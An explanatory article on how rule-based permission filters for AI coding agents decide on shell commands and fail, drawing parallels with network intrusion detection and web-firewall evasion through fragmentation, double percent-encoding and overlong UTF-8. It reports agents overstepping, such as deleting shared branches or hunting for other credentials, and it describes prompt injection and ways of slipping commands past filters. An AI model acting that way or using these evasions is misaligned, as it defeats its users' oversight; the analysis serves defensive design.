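# Exemptions and signature evasion in rule-based filters for AI agent actions

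## How a rule-based filter decides on an agent's action

An action filter is software that checks an AI agent's proposed action against written rules before another program carries it out. The filter allows the action, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. Coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's own machine, usually ship with such a filter because a wrong command there can delete work or send a password to a stranger. Action filters can mistakenly block harmless actions or approve actions their rules were meant to prevent.

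### Tool calls and shell commands

A coding agent consists of a language model and a host program around it. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (such as one that reads a file or fetches a web page) and supplies the tool's parameters. The host program decides whether to allow the request. If it does, it runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes this as a separation between the action a model proposes and the execution a host authorises. The action filter operates after the model proposes an action and before the host executes it.

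An agent's most powerful tool is usually a shell, such as Bash on Linux, which reads a line of text and starts the programs it names. For example, the line `npm test` starts npm, a JavaScript package manager, which then runs a project's tests. A single line can hold several commands, write their output to a file, or insert the output of one command into the text of another. Since a shell can start any program on the machine, an agent with access to it can do nearly everything its user could do by typing. The program that carries out an approved action is called the executor. In this case it is the shell, but it can also be a web application or a tool server.

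### Why developers approve actions in advance

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed documentation of the action filter in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the agent may read files without approval but needs approval for edits and most shell commands. Approval for edits lasts until the session ends. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the approval is permanent for that project.

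Many users take that option, because they can get dozens or hundreds of prompts in a working day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for a replacement for prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment,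 and developers may be more careful with their own files.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had hand-written at least one rule that approves shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming-language interpreter, such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It does not specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

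### Where unwanted commands come from

An agent can propose a harmful command even when its user means no harm. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do so. One is overeagerness, where the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched them, and issued a command to delete them. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Another reason is an honest mistake about what a command will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. A third is misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

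The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads steers it toward actions its user did not ask for. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page or file as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts the model should obey. An attacker can therefore plant a sentence in a bug report or a project's documentation, and an agent that reads it may treat it as an order. The success rate varies widely between models. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With the approval checks off, the attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against Anthropic's latest models and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

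A rule-based filter treats a command the same way whatever caused the agent to issue it. A mistaken delete command and an injected one can consist of the same characters, in which case a rule that blocks one also blocks the other.

### One command through Claude Code's filter

Suppose the model proposes `git status && timeout 30 npm test`. It lists the changed files and, if that succeeds, runs the project's tests with a 30-second limit. The steps that follow come from Anthropic's documentation.

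1. Claude Code splits the line at shell operators such as `&&`, `;` and `|`, and at line breaks. This leaves `git status` and `timeout 30 npm test`.
2. It strips certain wrappers, programs that run another program under some condition. The built-in list of wrappers includes `timeout`, so the remaining command is `npm test`.
3. It compares each part with the user's deny rules. A match on any part blocks the line, even if the matching command sits inside another command.
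4. It compares each part with the ask rules. A match on any part brings up a prompt.
5. It checks whether every part has approval. `git status` does, because Claude Code keeps a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only. `npm test` has approval only if an allow rule covers it.
6. If some part has no approval, the session's permission mode decides.

The first time the model proposes `npm test`, no rule covers it. In Manual mode, where a person reviews actions, Claude Code asks the user for approval and includes an option not to ask again for `npm test *`. If the user picks that option, Claude Code saves an allow rule, `Bash(npm test *)`, in a settings file for the project. When the model proposes the same command the next day, it runs without a prompt.

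The rule names a tool, Bash, and gives a text pattern in which the asterisk stands for any text. Such a pattern is called a signature, and it represents a kind of action that the filter should recognise. A denylist blocks the patterns on it and permits everything else, while an allowlist permits the patterns on it and blocks or escalates everything else. Claude Code combines both and resolves conflicts by checking deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, however specific the rules are. If a user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows one harmless listing command of them, the filter still blocks the listing command. Denials also hold across settings files, since Anthropic states that if any level denies a tool, no other level can allow it.

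The process is cautious in several ways when the text is ambiguous. If a command begins by setting an environment variable (a named value that programs can read), a deny rule still matches the command that follows, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of known-safe ones. File rules are similarly cautious about symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files. An allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either does. Claude Code asks for approval whenever it cannot fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. It checks output to a file separately, so permission to run a command does not include permission to write its output to any file.

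The last step, handling actions that no rule settles, has grown more important as people hand agents longer tasks. Anthropic documents several modes for it in Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks a person. In `dontAsk` mode, which is for unattended runs, it refuses the action. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, it sends the action to a classifier, a second language model that judges whether the action fits what the user asked for. Even then, it checks the written rules first, so the classifier never reviews a command that matches an allow rule, with some exceptions such as writes to protected files. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules, including those for whole interpreters, but keeps narrow ones such as a rule for exactly `npm test`.

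Programmers can also attach their own checks, called hooks, that run before the prompt and can approve or refuse a call. A hook's approval does not override a deny rule.

### What the filter reads and what it cannot observe

In all of these steps, the filter compares its rules with the text of the command the model wrote, after splitting and stripping it. It does this before anything runs, so it has no record of which files the command will change or which programs it will start.

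The text of a command such as `npm test` does not determine its effect. npm runs whatever test script the project defines, so the same command can have different effects in two projects, or in one project a week apart. UT Austin's teaching slides *Permissions and sandboxing* explain that permission rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start. A rule that forbids the agent to read a file applies to its file-reading tool and to the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself.

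The slides distinguish when an agent must ask for permission from what it can access, which users tend to treat as one question. Rules on text directly determine when the agent must ask, but only partly limit what it can access. A sandbox limits access to files, network and processes through the operating system, which enforces those limits regardless of the command's text.

### A formal definition

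To measure how often a filter fails, a researcher needs a definition of failure that does not depend on whether a command looks suspicious. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, a study of eight coding agents, supplies one. Li's name for an action filter is a gate, and the definition gives it a parser, a set of rules and a confinement setting. The parser turns a command string *s* into a list of simple commands. The rules turn the list into a decision:

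δ(*s*) = rules(parse(*s*)), where δ(*s*) is one of allow, ask or deny.

The confinement setting fixes the operating-system limits, if any, under which an approved command runs.

When the decision is "allow", the gate passes the original string *s*, rather than the parsed list, to the shell. The shell then parses *s* again by its own rules. All eight agents in the study work this way. The study did not include Claude Code.

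The other half of the definition concerns effects. Eff(*s*, σ) denotes what happens when Bash runs *s* without confinement in a state σ, which covers the project folder, the rest of the file system and the environment variables. Li defines effects as the programs that start and the lasting changes to files. A policy Π divides these effects into permitted and prohibited ones. An input is active if Eff(*s*, σ) contains at least one prohibited effect. A violation, or false approval, occurs when the gate allows an active input, that is, when δ(*s*) = allow.

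Under this definition, a string that looks like an attack but does nothing when Bash runs it is not active, so a filter's decision on it does not affect the measurement. Whether a command is active also depends on the state, since a command that overwrites a file in one folder may fail harmlessly in another. A decision to ask never counts as a violation, whatever the person then answers. This makes filters that ask often look safer than they are if people refuse as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did. However, the definition measures effects without confinement, so a sandbox may still contain the damage from a false approval. Li also leaves out breaches of confidentiality, so a command that only reads a secret file outside the project is not a violation, though most users would want a filter to stop it.

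### Older filters with the same structure

An intrusion detection system monitors events in a computer or network for signs of security violations. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, uses the name intrusion prevention system only for software that also tries to stop the violations. A network-based system can parse passing traffic and compare it with signatures of known attacks, while the computer that receives the traffic interprets it independently.

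A web application firewall checks each incoming request against a set of rules before passing it to the website's application. The application then decodes the request again, and may decode it differently than the firewall did.

In both cases, a parser passes its output to a set of rules, and a separate program acts on the original input. Engineers had decades of experience with the weaknesses of this arrangement before anyone placed a filter between a language model and a shell.

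### Two error rates

A filter can make two kinds of error, false approvals and false alarms. The false-approval rate is the share of policy-breaking actions that the filter allows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or escalates to a person. Security engineers also call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.

Reducing the number of harmful actions a filter lets through tends to increase the number of harmless ones it stops, and vice versa. An allow rule for exactly `npm test` leaves the user to answer a prompt for every other npm command. Widening the rule to all npm commands removes those prompts, but also lets the agent publish a package to the public registry without asking. A deny rule broad enough to catch every dangerous use of a program will also catch many routine ones. Harmful and harmless commands use mostly the same words, so any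 text-based boundary between them misclassifies some of each. NIST (2003) had already observed that an intrusion detection system's probability of detection varies with its false-positive rate, and that an operator can tune the system to favour either.

Anthropic measured the same trade-off between false alarms and misses in auto mode's classifier, which uses a language model instead of fixed patterns. The classifier's first stage is a quick check with instructions to block when in doubt. On its own, this stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first stage stops, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is a rough estimate because the sample is small, but misses also rose on a larger set of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data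 to outsiders, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Rule-based filters that escalate fewer harmless commands tend to wrongly allow more of the others. Four of the filters that Li tested escalated under 4% of harmless read-only commands and wrongly allowed between 12 and 53 of 316 other commands, while two that escalated 17% and 23% wrongly allowed only 2 each. A designer who keeps the same parser and the same kind of rule and changes only the threshold faces this trade-off, but a filter with better information about what a command does can make fewer errors of both kinds.

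A filter's false-alarm rate can also affect its false-approval rate through the people who answer its prompts. On 10,000 mostly harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% means about 850 interruptions, and a rate of 0.4% means 40. If each interruption makes the next answer less careful, as the decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests, then a strict filter wears down the attention its escalations depend on. Users may also respond to the interruptions by writing broad allow rules, which raise the filter's false-approval rate. A filter's strictness on paper therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much protection it gives after a few months of use.

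### Interpretation, signatures and exemptions

Some false approvals begin in the parser. If the filter and the executor split the same input into commands differently, the rules are applied to a command that the executor never runs, or they miss one that it does run. Better rules cannot fix this parsing mismatch, because they would still be applied to the wrong list of commands.

Other failures occur even when both programs agree on every word. A signature stands for a kind of action, but the same action can usually be written in many ways, and a pattern covers only those its author thought of. Anthropic states in its documentation that a deny rule for a command covers the form that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Allow rules have the same weakness, since a pattern that begins with the name of a harmless program also matches commands whose arguments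 make that program do something else.

An exemption is a rule or default that lets an action skip a check it would otherwise face. The built-in set of read-only commands is an exemption, and so is each "don't ask again" choice. Exemptions can cause false approvals even when the parser and patterns work as intended. For example, a developer tired of approving test scripts may allow every Python command, which exempts anything a Python program can do, including actions that a separate rule forbids by name. Usually the exemption is reasonable for the commands its author had in mind but covers too many others.

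A single decision often involves all three causes. An allow rule is an exemption written as a signature, and the filter applies it to a parser's output. An error in the exemption, the signature or the parser is enough to cause a false approval.

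## Network intrusion detection and the problem of differing interpretations

Network engineers dealt with parsing mismatches long before coding agents existed. A network intrusion detection system is usually a passive monitor that receives a copy of every packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) while the original travels on to the target machine. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that this design has two basic faults. The copies do not contain enough information to determine how the target will interpret the traffic, and when the monitor fails, traffic still reaches the target unmonitored.

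### What a passive monitor cannot determine

A message too long for one packet travels in pieces. The sender numbers the pieces because they may arrive out of order, twice or not at all, and the target uses the numbers to rebuild the message. A monitor that searches for a signature has to rebuild the same message, so it has to predict which pieces the target will accept and where the target will put each one.

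Target machines can handle the same packets differently. Most reject a packet with a wrong checksum, a number computed from the contents to reveal damage, but some older systems accept it. When two pieces cover the same position with different data, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux preferred the newer data in some cases. The route also affects which packets reach the target. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter runs out. A monitor a few routers ahead of the target can therefore copy a packet that never arrives. Even knowing every operating system on the network would not settle every case, because a machine that has run out of memory drops packets it would normally accept.

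Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, sorted these ambiguities by cause. A monitor may lack code for part of a protocol (the rules by which machines exchange data), and a careful programmer can add it. If the ambiguity comes from the target's software or from the route, careful programming helps only when outside information is available. Raising an alarm at every oddity is a poor substitute, because ordinary traffic includes many strange but harmless packets and such an alarm indicates only that somebody may be attacking, without identifying the attack.

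### Insertion and evasion

Suppose a monitor searches for the word STOP, and a sender transmits its messages one letter at a time.

In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a piece that the target rejects. For example, the sender transmits S, T, X, O, P and gives the X a defect that makes the target discard it. The target reads STOP, but a monitor with laxer rules keeps the X, rebuilds STXOP and finds no match for the signature STOP.

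In an evasion attack, the target accepts a piece that the monitor rejects. The sender transmits S, T, O, P, with the O in an unusual form that only the target accepts. The target again reads STOP, while the monitor rebuilds STP.

Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but increases evasion, and making it laxer does the reverse. Preventing both requires the monitor to interpret input the same way the target does. Some inputs cannot be interpreted correctly without information about the target. For example, if the sender transmits both an O and an E for the third position, each in a valid piece, one machine will read STOP and another STEP.

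Insertion can also cause false alarms, when a piece that only the monitor accepts completes the forbidden word. Ptacek and Newsham considered this a serious danger in products that responded to attacks by blocking the apparent source. An attacker could forge traffic from an important address, such as that of the site's own name server, and the product would then cut the site off from that address.

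### Failing open and failing closed

A security system fails open if disabling it leaves what it protected accessible but unprotected. It fails closed if disabling it also cuts off access. A good firewall fails closed, so an attacker who crashes it causes only an outage. A passive monitor always fails open because it has no control over the traffic.

Attackers can exhaust the monitor's processor, memory or disk. The monitor is easier to overload than the machines behind it because each machine handles only its own connections, while the monitor has to track all of them. For example, an attacker can send the first fragments of many messages and never send the rest, which fills the monitor's memory with pieces it cannot yet discard.

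### Tests of four products

Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products of the time: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR. All four detected a known attack on web servers when it was sent normally. The next 25 tests sent the same request in unusual ways to a machine running the FreeBSD operating system, which served as the control. Each product should have reported an attack when FreeBSD rebuilt the request and reported nothing when it did not.

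An attacker could evade every product completely. The table gives the results for three kinds of test.

| Product | Attacks detected in fragmented packets | Invalid pieces wrongly accepted | Attack in a connection's opening packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | detected |
| NetRanger | 0 of 6 | 1 of 2 | missed |
| SessionWall-3 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 | missed |
| NFR | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | detected |

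The fragmentation results are the worst, but they are weak evidence that passive monitoring is flawed in principle. Splitting packets into fragments is a normal network function, and the products failed even when the fragments arrived complete and in order. Vendors can fix this by writing the missing code. Ptacek and Newsham thought some failures were so basic that the vendors seemed not to have tested their products in depth.

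The other two columns fit the trade-off between insertion and evasion. RealSecure and NFR accepted every invalid piece but found the attack in the opening packet, while the stricter SessionWall-3 and NetRanger missed it there. This may be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only four products and one such test.

The comparison between products is also uneven. Ptacek and Newsham could reach NetRanger only over the internet, at an organisation that already used it, and seven of the 27 tests (including two plain ones) did not run. NFR was a general monitoring engine from which a customer could build an intrusion detection system. One bug could make a product fail a whole group of tests, so the number of failures does not measure quality.

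### Traffic normalisation

Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normaliser, a device in the path of incoming traffic that removes the ambiguity before the traffic reaches the monitor.

1. It receives each packet before the monitor and the target do.
2. It discards packets that break the protocol's rules, such as those with a wrong checksum.
3. It rewrites fields that different machines treat differently. If a packet's router counter is too low to reach the furthest machine on the site, the normaliser raises it.
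4. It holds fragments until it has the whole packet, then joins them.
5. It keeps a copy of data that the target has not yet acknowledged. If a later packet carries different data for the same position, it substitutes the original data.
6. It forwards the result, and the monitor and the target both receive this version.

In the example with two candidates for the third letter, suppose the O arrives first. The normaliser changes the later E to an O, so the target reads STOP whichever piece it keeps. The normaliser needs no information about how the target chooses between the pieces.

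Handley and colleagues looked for ambiguities by going through the packet headers field by field and asking how different machines might treat each possible value. They identified 73 normalisations and implemented 54 of them in a program called norm. They also normalised fields for which they knew of no attack, reasoning that this would block some attacks nobody had thought of. They tested norm by editing recorded traffic to contain an anomaly, confirming that the program removed it, and running the output through norm again to check that nothing else changed. A correct normaliser leaves its own output unchanged because that output is already in canonical form.

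On a PC that cost under $1,000, norm processed 101,000 packets per second of ordinary recorded traffic with every check on, or 397 megabits per second. Copying the same packets without processing them was about seven times as fast. The rate fell to about 60,000 packets per second when the traffic contained two copies of every packet of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections. Badly scrambled fragments were harder to process, and in the worst test norm put out only 19 megabits per second. These tests ran in memory and left out the work of moving packets on and off the network. Handley and colleagues inferred that a version inside the operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions, though an attack with scrambled fragments might make it drop some traffic.

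Normalisation also changes legitimate traffic. In a recording of 100,000 packets from a research laboratory, norm made 112,308 changes, more than one per packet. Most were small edits to header fields that no user would notice, but some normalisations break useful functions:

- Raising the router counter breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that sends packets with deliberately low counters to discover a route. If the site's routing contains a loop through the normaliser, packets may also circulate forever.
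- Clearing the flag that forbids fragmentation breaks the method by which machines find the largest packet a route can carry.
- Removing an option that lets machines send more data before waiting for a reply slows fast, long-distance connections.

The last of these follows from what Handley and colleagues call the cold-start problem. Two machines agree on the option when they open a connection, and later packets do not repeat it. A normaliser that restarts mid-connection has no record of the agreement, so it cannot determine which packets the target will accept. An operator has to forbid the option, store the record somewhere that survives a restart, or tolerate the ambiguity.

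Because the normaliser is in the traffic path, it can fail closed. When its memory runs short, it can drop connections that make no progress and keep the rest. An attacker may then try to make it drop legitimate connections, so failing closed reduces the risk of missed attacks but increases the risk of outages.

One ambiguity remained that no normaliser at this level could remove. TCP lets a sender mark a byte as urgent, and a setting in the receiving program determines whether that byte appears in the message. Both readings are valid, and nothing in the packet indicates which one the program will use.

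### Active mapping

A monitor could instead follow every possible reading at once. This works when there are few readings, but each two-way ambiguity doubles the number. A message with 20 such ambiguities has 2²⁰ readings, or about a million, and an attacker can add more at will.

Active mapping, which Shankar and Paxson introduced in 2003, lets the monitor interpret traffic as each target would. Before monitoring starts, a mapping program sends test packets to every machine on the site. It uses the replies to work out how many routers away each machine is and how that machine resolves ambiguities, such as whether it keeps the first or the later of two conflicting pieces. It stores the results in a profile for each network address. When ambiguous traffic arrives, the monitor looks up the destination and applies that machine's rules. If the O arrives before the E, the monitor reads STOP for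 a machine that keeps the first piece and STEP for one that keeps the later piece.

The method does not modify traffic, so it does not break traceroute or slow any connection, and most of the work is done in advance. However, the monitor is still passive and still fails open.

Its accuracy depends on the profiles. *Evasion Techniques* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) lists several ways these go wrong. Many networks reassign addresses or put several machines behind one address, so a profile may describe the wrong machine. Firewalls can block the test packets, and busy routers can lose them. A monitor can instead infer a machine's operating system from its normal traffic, without test packets, but the inference may be imprecise if that traffic doesn't include the right packets.

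Profiles also go out of date. Snort and Suricata, two widely used intrusion detection systems, let an administrator assign each machine a profile, which is a set of rules for joining overlapping pieces of data. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, note that these rules come from tests published in 2005 and 2007. Their own tests showed that Windows and Linux had since changed how they join overlapping IP fragments, though the TCP rules had barely changed. Snort, Suricata and a third system, Zeek, which has only one set of rules, all remained open to some insertion and evasion attacks. The standard for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing protocol, has banned overlapping fragments since 2017, yet the three monitors still handled them differently from the operating systems in some cases.

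A profile can be incomplete even when it is current. Two pieces of data can overlap in nine ways, so a tester can check them all. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) reports a preliminary check of Snort and Suricata against recent versions of Windows, Debian Linux and OpenBSD. Both monitors matched all three operating systems on every two-piece case. With three pieces, Snort still matched Windows on every case, but every other pairing of monitor and operating system differed on some. A rule that correctly describes how a machine resolves one conflict may therefore not predict how it resolves two together.

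### What persisted in later products

More than a decade after the 1998 study, Cheng and colleagues tested Snort and two anonymised commercial products, all of which could block traffic as well as report it. In each test, they took an attack that the product detected in plain form and applied a technique to disguise it.

The products had largely fixed the packet-level problems. All three handled 18 of 20 ways to rearrange or corrupt traffic, including the fragmentation that had defeated every product in 1998. The commercial products did this partly by normalising traffic, which meant resetting router counters, joining fragments, removing options and dropping invalid packets.

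The two remaining techniques relied on cutting a TCP message into very small segments. Cheng and colleagues examined Snort's source code to find out why this still worked. With the smallest segments, Snort passed only the first 269 bytes of the message to its signature check, which left out two of the four strings the signature required. With slightly larger segments, it passed on 484 bytes and detected the attack. The evasion worked because Snort applied its signature before it had rebuilt enough of the message, even though its settings allowed it unlimited space. It did not depend on Snort and the target following different rules.

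Attacks that changed the content of the message were more successful. All three products missed a database attack in four of five rewritten forms. Web application firewalls share this weakness and try to address it by normalising requests. Encrypting the attack code also defeated Snort and one of the commercial products. Cheng and colleagues then tried an emulator, which runs suspicious code in a simulated processor and classifies it by its behaviour. It recognised 24 of 28 disguised samples. Emulation takes much more computing than comparing text, which limits its use on a busy network.

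### How far the comparison holds for agents

An agent's action filter has an advantage over a passive monitor because it can stop a command before the executor receives it. It still fails open if the host program runs the command when the filter crashes, times out or cannot parse the text. When Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it fails closed by asking for approval.

The filter's developer can also know exactly which shell, and which version of it, will execute the commands. The shell usually runs on the same machine as the filter, with no routers in between. A developer can give both the same commands and compare the results, as Li did with an isolated copy of Bash. In 1998, by contrast, an intrusion detection vendor had to allow for every operating system that a customer might connect to the network.

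Li nevertheless found parsing mismatches in some of the eight agents, whose shells parse each approved command again. These agents could do better with available information that the 1998 monitors lacked, but their design does not use it.

Some uncertainty would remain even if the filter contained an exact copy of the shell's parser. The shell fills in variables and file names as it runs a command, so the final text depends on the state of the machine at that moment. The program it starts then interprets its arguments by its own rules. TCP's urgent byte posed a similar problem, because its meaning depended on a program beyond the layer the normaliser handled.

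Active mapping and traffic normalisation both have counterparts for agents. A filter that imitates the shell's parser resembles active mapping, and its developers have to update it when the shell changes. A component that rewrites commands into canonical form resembles a traffic normaliser. An agent's designer can go further and have the executor run the parsed command directly, so that the command is interpreted only once.

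Speed is less of an obstacle for an agent filter than for norm, which had to process tens of thousands of packets per second, because an agent usually needs seconds to produce its next command. Refusing ambiguous input may also do less harm. An agent can often respond to a refusal by proposing a plainer command, whereas a network device that drops an odd packet can break an innocent user's connection. If the filter escalates the command instead of refusing it, a person has to answer the prompt.

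## Encoded input and web application firewalls

A web application firewall works on complete requests, after other software has put the packets back in order, but the text in a request may still be encoded. An encoding is a rule for writing characters as other characters or as bytes, and web encodings often allow several ways to write the same character. A firewall that searches for a word before decoding the request can miss it, even though the application receives the word after decoding.

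### Percent-encoding

Web addresses allow a limited set of characters, some of which have special meanings. For example, a slash separates the parts of a path, and a question mark begins a query. *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005) defines percent-encoding as the way to write everything else. The sender replaces a character with a percent sign and the character's number in two hexadecimal digits (base 16, with the digits 0–9 and A–F). A space is number 32, or 20 in hexadecimal, so it becomes `%20`.

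A sender can percent-encode letters even though they don't need it. The letter t becomes `%74`, e becomes `%65` and a becomes `%61`. If a filter blocks any address containing the word `tea`, the sender can write each letter plainly or in encoded form, which gives 2³ = 8 spellings, including `%74ea`, `t%65a` and `%74%65%61`. All eight mean the same thing under the standard, but a filter that compares raw text catches only the plain `tea`. Each further letter at least doubles the number of spellings, so a ten-letter word has over a thousand. Listing them all in a denylist is impractical, but the filter can decode the address and then search for `tea` once.

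Under the standard, programs that create addresses should leave letters and digits unencoded, so an encoded letter is unusual in legitimate traffic. It is still allowed, and a filter that blocked every address containing one would cause some false alarms. Berners-Lee notes, for instance, that older software often encodes the tilde, which also needs no encoding.

Decoding is less simple for characters that have a special meaning, such as the slash. `tea/coffee` is a path with two parts, while `tea%2Fcoffee` is a single part whose name contains a slash. A program has to split the address at its real slashes before decoding the parts, or it will mistake the encoded slash for a separator. A character's meaning can also depend on where it appears. According to MDN's *Percent-encoding*, a reference page for web developers, form data may use a plus sign for a space, whereas addresses use `%20`.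 A filter therefore needs to know which part of the request text came from to decode it correctly.

### The order and number of decoding steps

The research organisation MITRE maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration. Two of the catalogue's entries describe what goes wrong when a program decodes and checks input in the wrong order.

MITRE's *CWE-180* covers programs that validate input before they canonicalise it, or reduce it to a single standard form. In the entry's example, a program that should serve files only from one folder checks that the requested path begins with that folder's name, and then works out where the path leads. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a path can begin with the permitted folder's name and still lead outside it. Such a path passes the check, and the program returns a location outside the folder. The corrected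 program works out the final location before checking it. The check in this example is an allowlist, so the weakness can affect allowlists as well as lists of forbidden words.

MITRE's *CWE-174* covers programs that decode the same input twice with a check in between. The percent sign has its own code, `%25`, so a sender can encode text that already contains an encoding:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
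| The request as sent | `%2574ea` |
| After the first decoding, when the filter checks it | `%74ea` |
| After the second decoding, when the application uses it | `tea` |

The filter did decode before checking, but the application then decoded again.

If the filter also decoded twice, it would catch this case, but it would raise false alarms when the application decodes only once. In that application, `%2574ea` means the literal text `%74ea`, which somebody might type when searching a programming manual. The filter would decode it to `tea`, a word the application never receives. As with the strict and lax network monitors, neither more decoding nor less is safer in general, so the filter has to decode exactly as many times as the application does.

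MITRE advises programmers to decode input fully into the form the application uses, then check it, and never decode it again. ESAPI, a library of security functions for web developers, avoids having to decide how many times to decode. According to ESAPI's *DefaultEncoder*, the library can unwrap nested and mixed encodings, but by default it raises an error when it finds them. Legitimate software rarely needs to encode text twice, so this default causes few problems on most sites, although it does block someone who searches a manual for text encoded this way.

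### Overlong forms in UTF-8

Unicode, the worldwide character list, gives every character a number. UTF-8, the web's usual text encoding, stores that number in one to four bytes. Small numbers fit in one byte, but a program could also pad a small number with leading zeros and store it in two or three bytes, much as a person can write 7 as 007. This is called an overlong form.

Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, states that each character has only one valid encoding and that decoders must protect against invalid ones. Earlier, version 3.0 of the Unicode Standard forbade programs to produce overlong forms but let them read such forms without checking for them, which made conversion simpler. The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigendum #1* (2000) withdrew the permission to read them and explained the risk. If one program checks bytes for forbidden characters but not for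 overlong forms, and a second program then reads the overlong forms as ordinary characters while converting the bytes to another encoding, the converted text may contain characters that the first program should have removed.

The correction took effect in November 2000, but some programs took years to adopt it. Yergeau reports that a widespread virus used an overlong form in 2001 to get a forbidden path past web servers' checks. According to unicodebook's *Unicode issues*, the XML library libxml2 had a flaw in its handling of invalid UTF-8 until January 2008.

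According to guidance from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, a decoder that recognises an invalid sequence may stop with an error, insert a replacement character, read the bytes in a different encoding, or drop them. If the application drops invalid bytes after the filter has checked the text, the letters on either side join and can form a word that was not there during the check. Stopping with an error avoids this.

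### What a canonical form needs

A filter can avoid comparing every spelling if something first reduces all of them to one. Write *c* for the reduction and *c*(*x*) for its result on a text *x*. It needs two properties:

- If *x* and *y* are equivalent, then *c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*).
- For every *x*, *c*(*c*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*). Applying the reduction again changes nothing.

The first property lets one rule cover every spelling. The second, idempotence, means that another program can apply the same reduction later without changing the result. If the result did change, the filter could check the output of the first pass while the application used the output of the second.

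Plain percent-decoding fails the second condition because it turns `%2574ea` into `%74ea` on the first pass and into `tea` on the second. Repeating the decoding until nothing changes would satisfy the condition but erase the difference between the word `tea` and the literal text `%74ea`. The address standard implies a better reduction, which replaces encoded letters and digits with plain ones, leaves an encoded percent sign alone, and writes hexadecimal digits in capitals. This turns `%74ea` into `tea` and leaves `%2574ea` unchanged however often a program applies it.

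Unicode text needs its own reduction because UTF-8 fixes the bytes for each character but not the choice of characters. For example, é can be one character or a plain e followed by a separate accent, which looks identical on screen. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2025) specifies standard reductions for such cases and lists both properties above among their design goals. Before version 4.1, an error in the specification's wording meant that programs following it exactly were not idempotent on some rare sequences, while programs following its examples and reference code were. Two carefully written normalisers could therefore disagree. The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigenda to the Unicode Standard* dates the repair to February 2005.

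Handley and colleagues tested their traffic normaliser for idempotence by running it on its own output. This test is easy to run, but it cannot show that the normalisation is correct, because a program that changes nothing would also pass. Whistler points out that joining two normalised strings can produce an unnormalised one, since an accent at the start of the second may combine with a letter at the end of the first. A filter should therefore check text after the last program has assembled it.

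### WAFFLED

Firewall vendors have known about disguised attack text for years and have countermeasures for most of it. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) altered the structure of the request around the attack text without changing the text itself.

The researchers tested AWS WAF, Microsoft Azure WAF, Cloudflare, Google Cloud Armor and the open-source firewall ModSecurity, all with default settings. They placed small applications behind each firewall, built on common web frameworks (libraries that handle requests for the programmer). The paper lists seven frameworks, including Flask, Express, Laravel and Spring Boot, but gives the number as six when it reports the total number of requests.

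The requests carried data in three formats. JSON stores data as named values, and XML encloses it in tags. Multipart form data, which websites use for file uploads, divides the request into parts with a separator that the sender chooses and states at the top.

1. A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, built a request from a grammar of the format. The request contained a simple attack text that every firewall blocked in preliminary tests.
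2. The fuzzer altered something other than the attack text, such as a header, a separator or the name of a field.
3. It sent the request through a firewall to the applications.
4. Each application parsed whatever reached it, using the framework's own parser or a popular add-on.
5. A script compared the parsed fields with the original attack text and recorded a bypass if the text had arrived intact.

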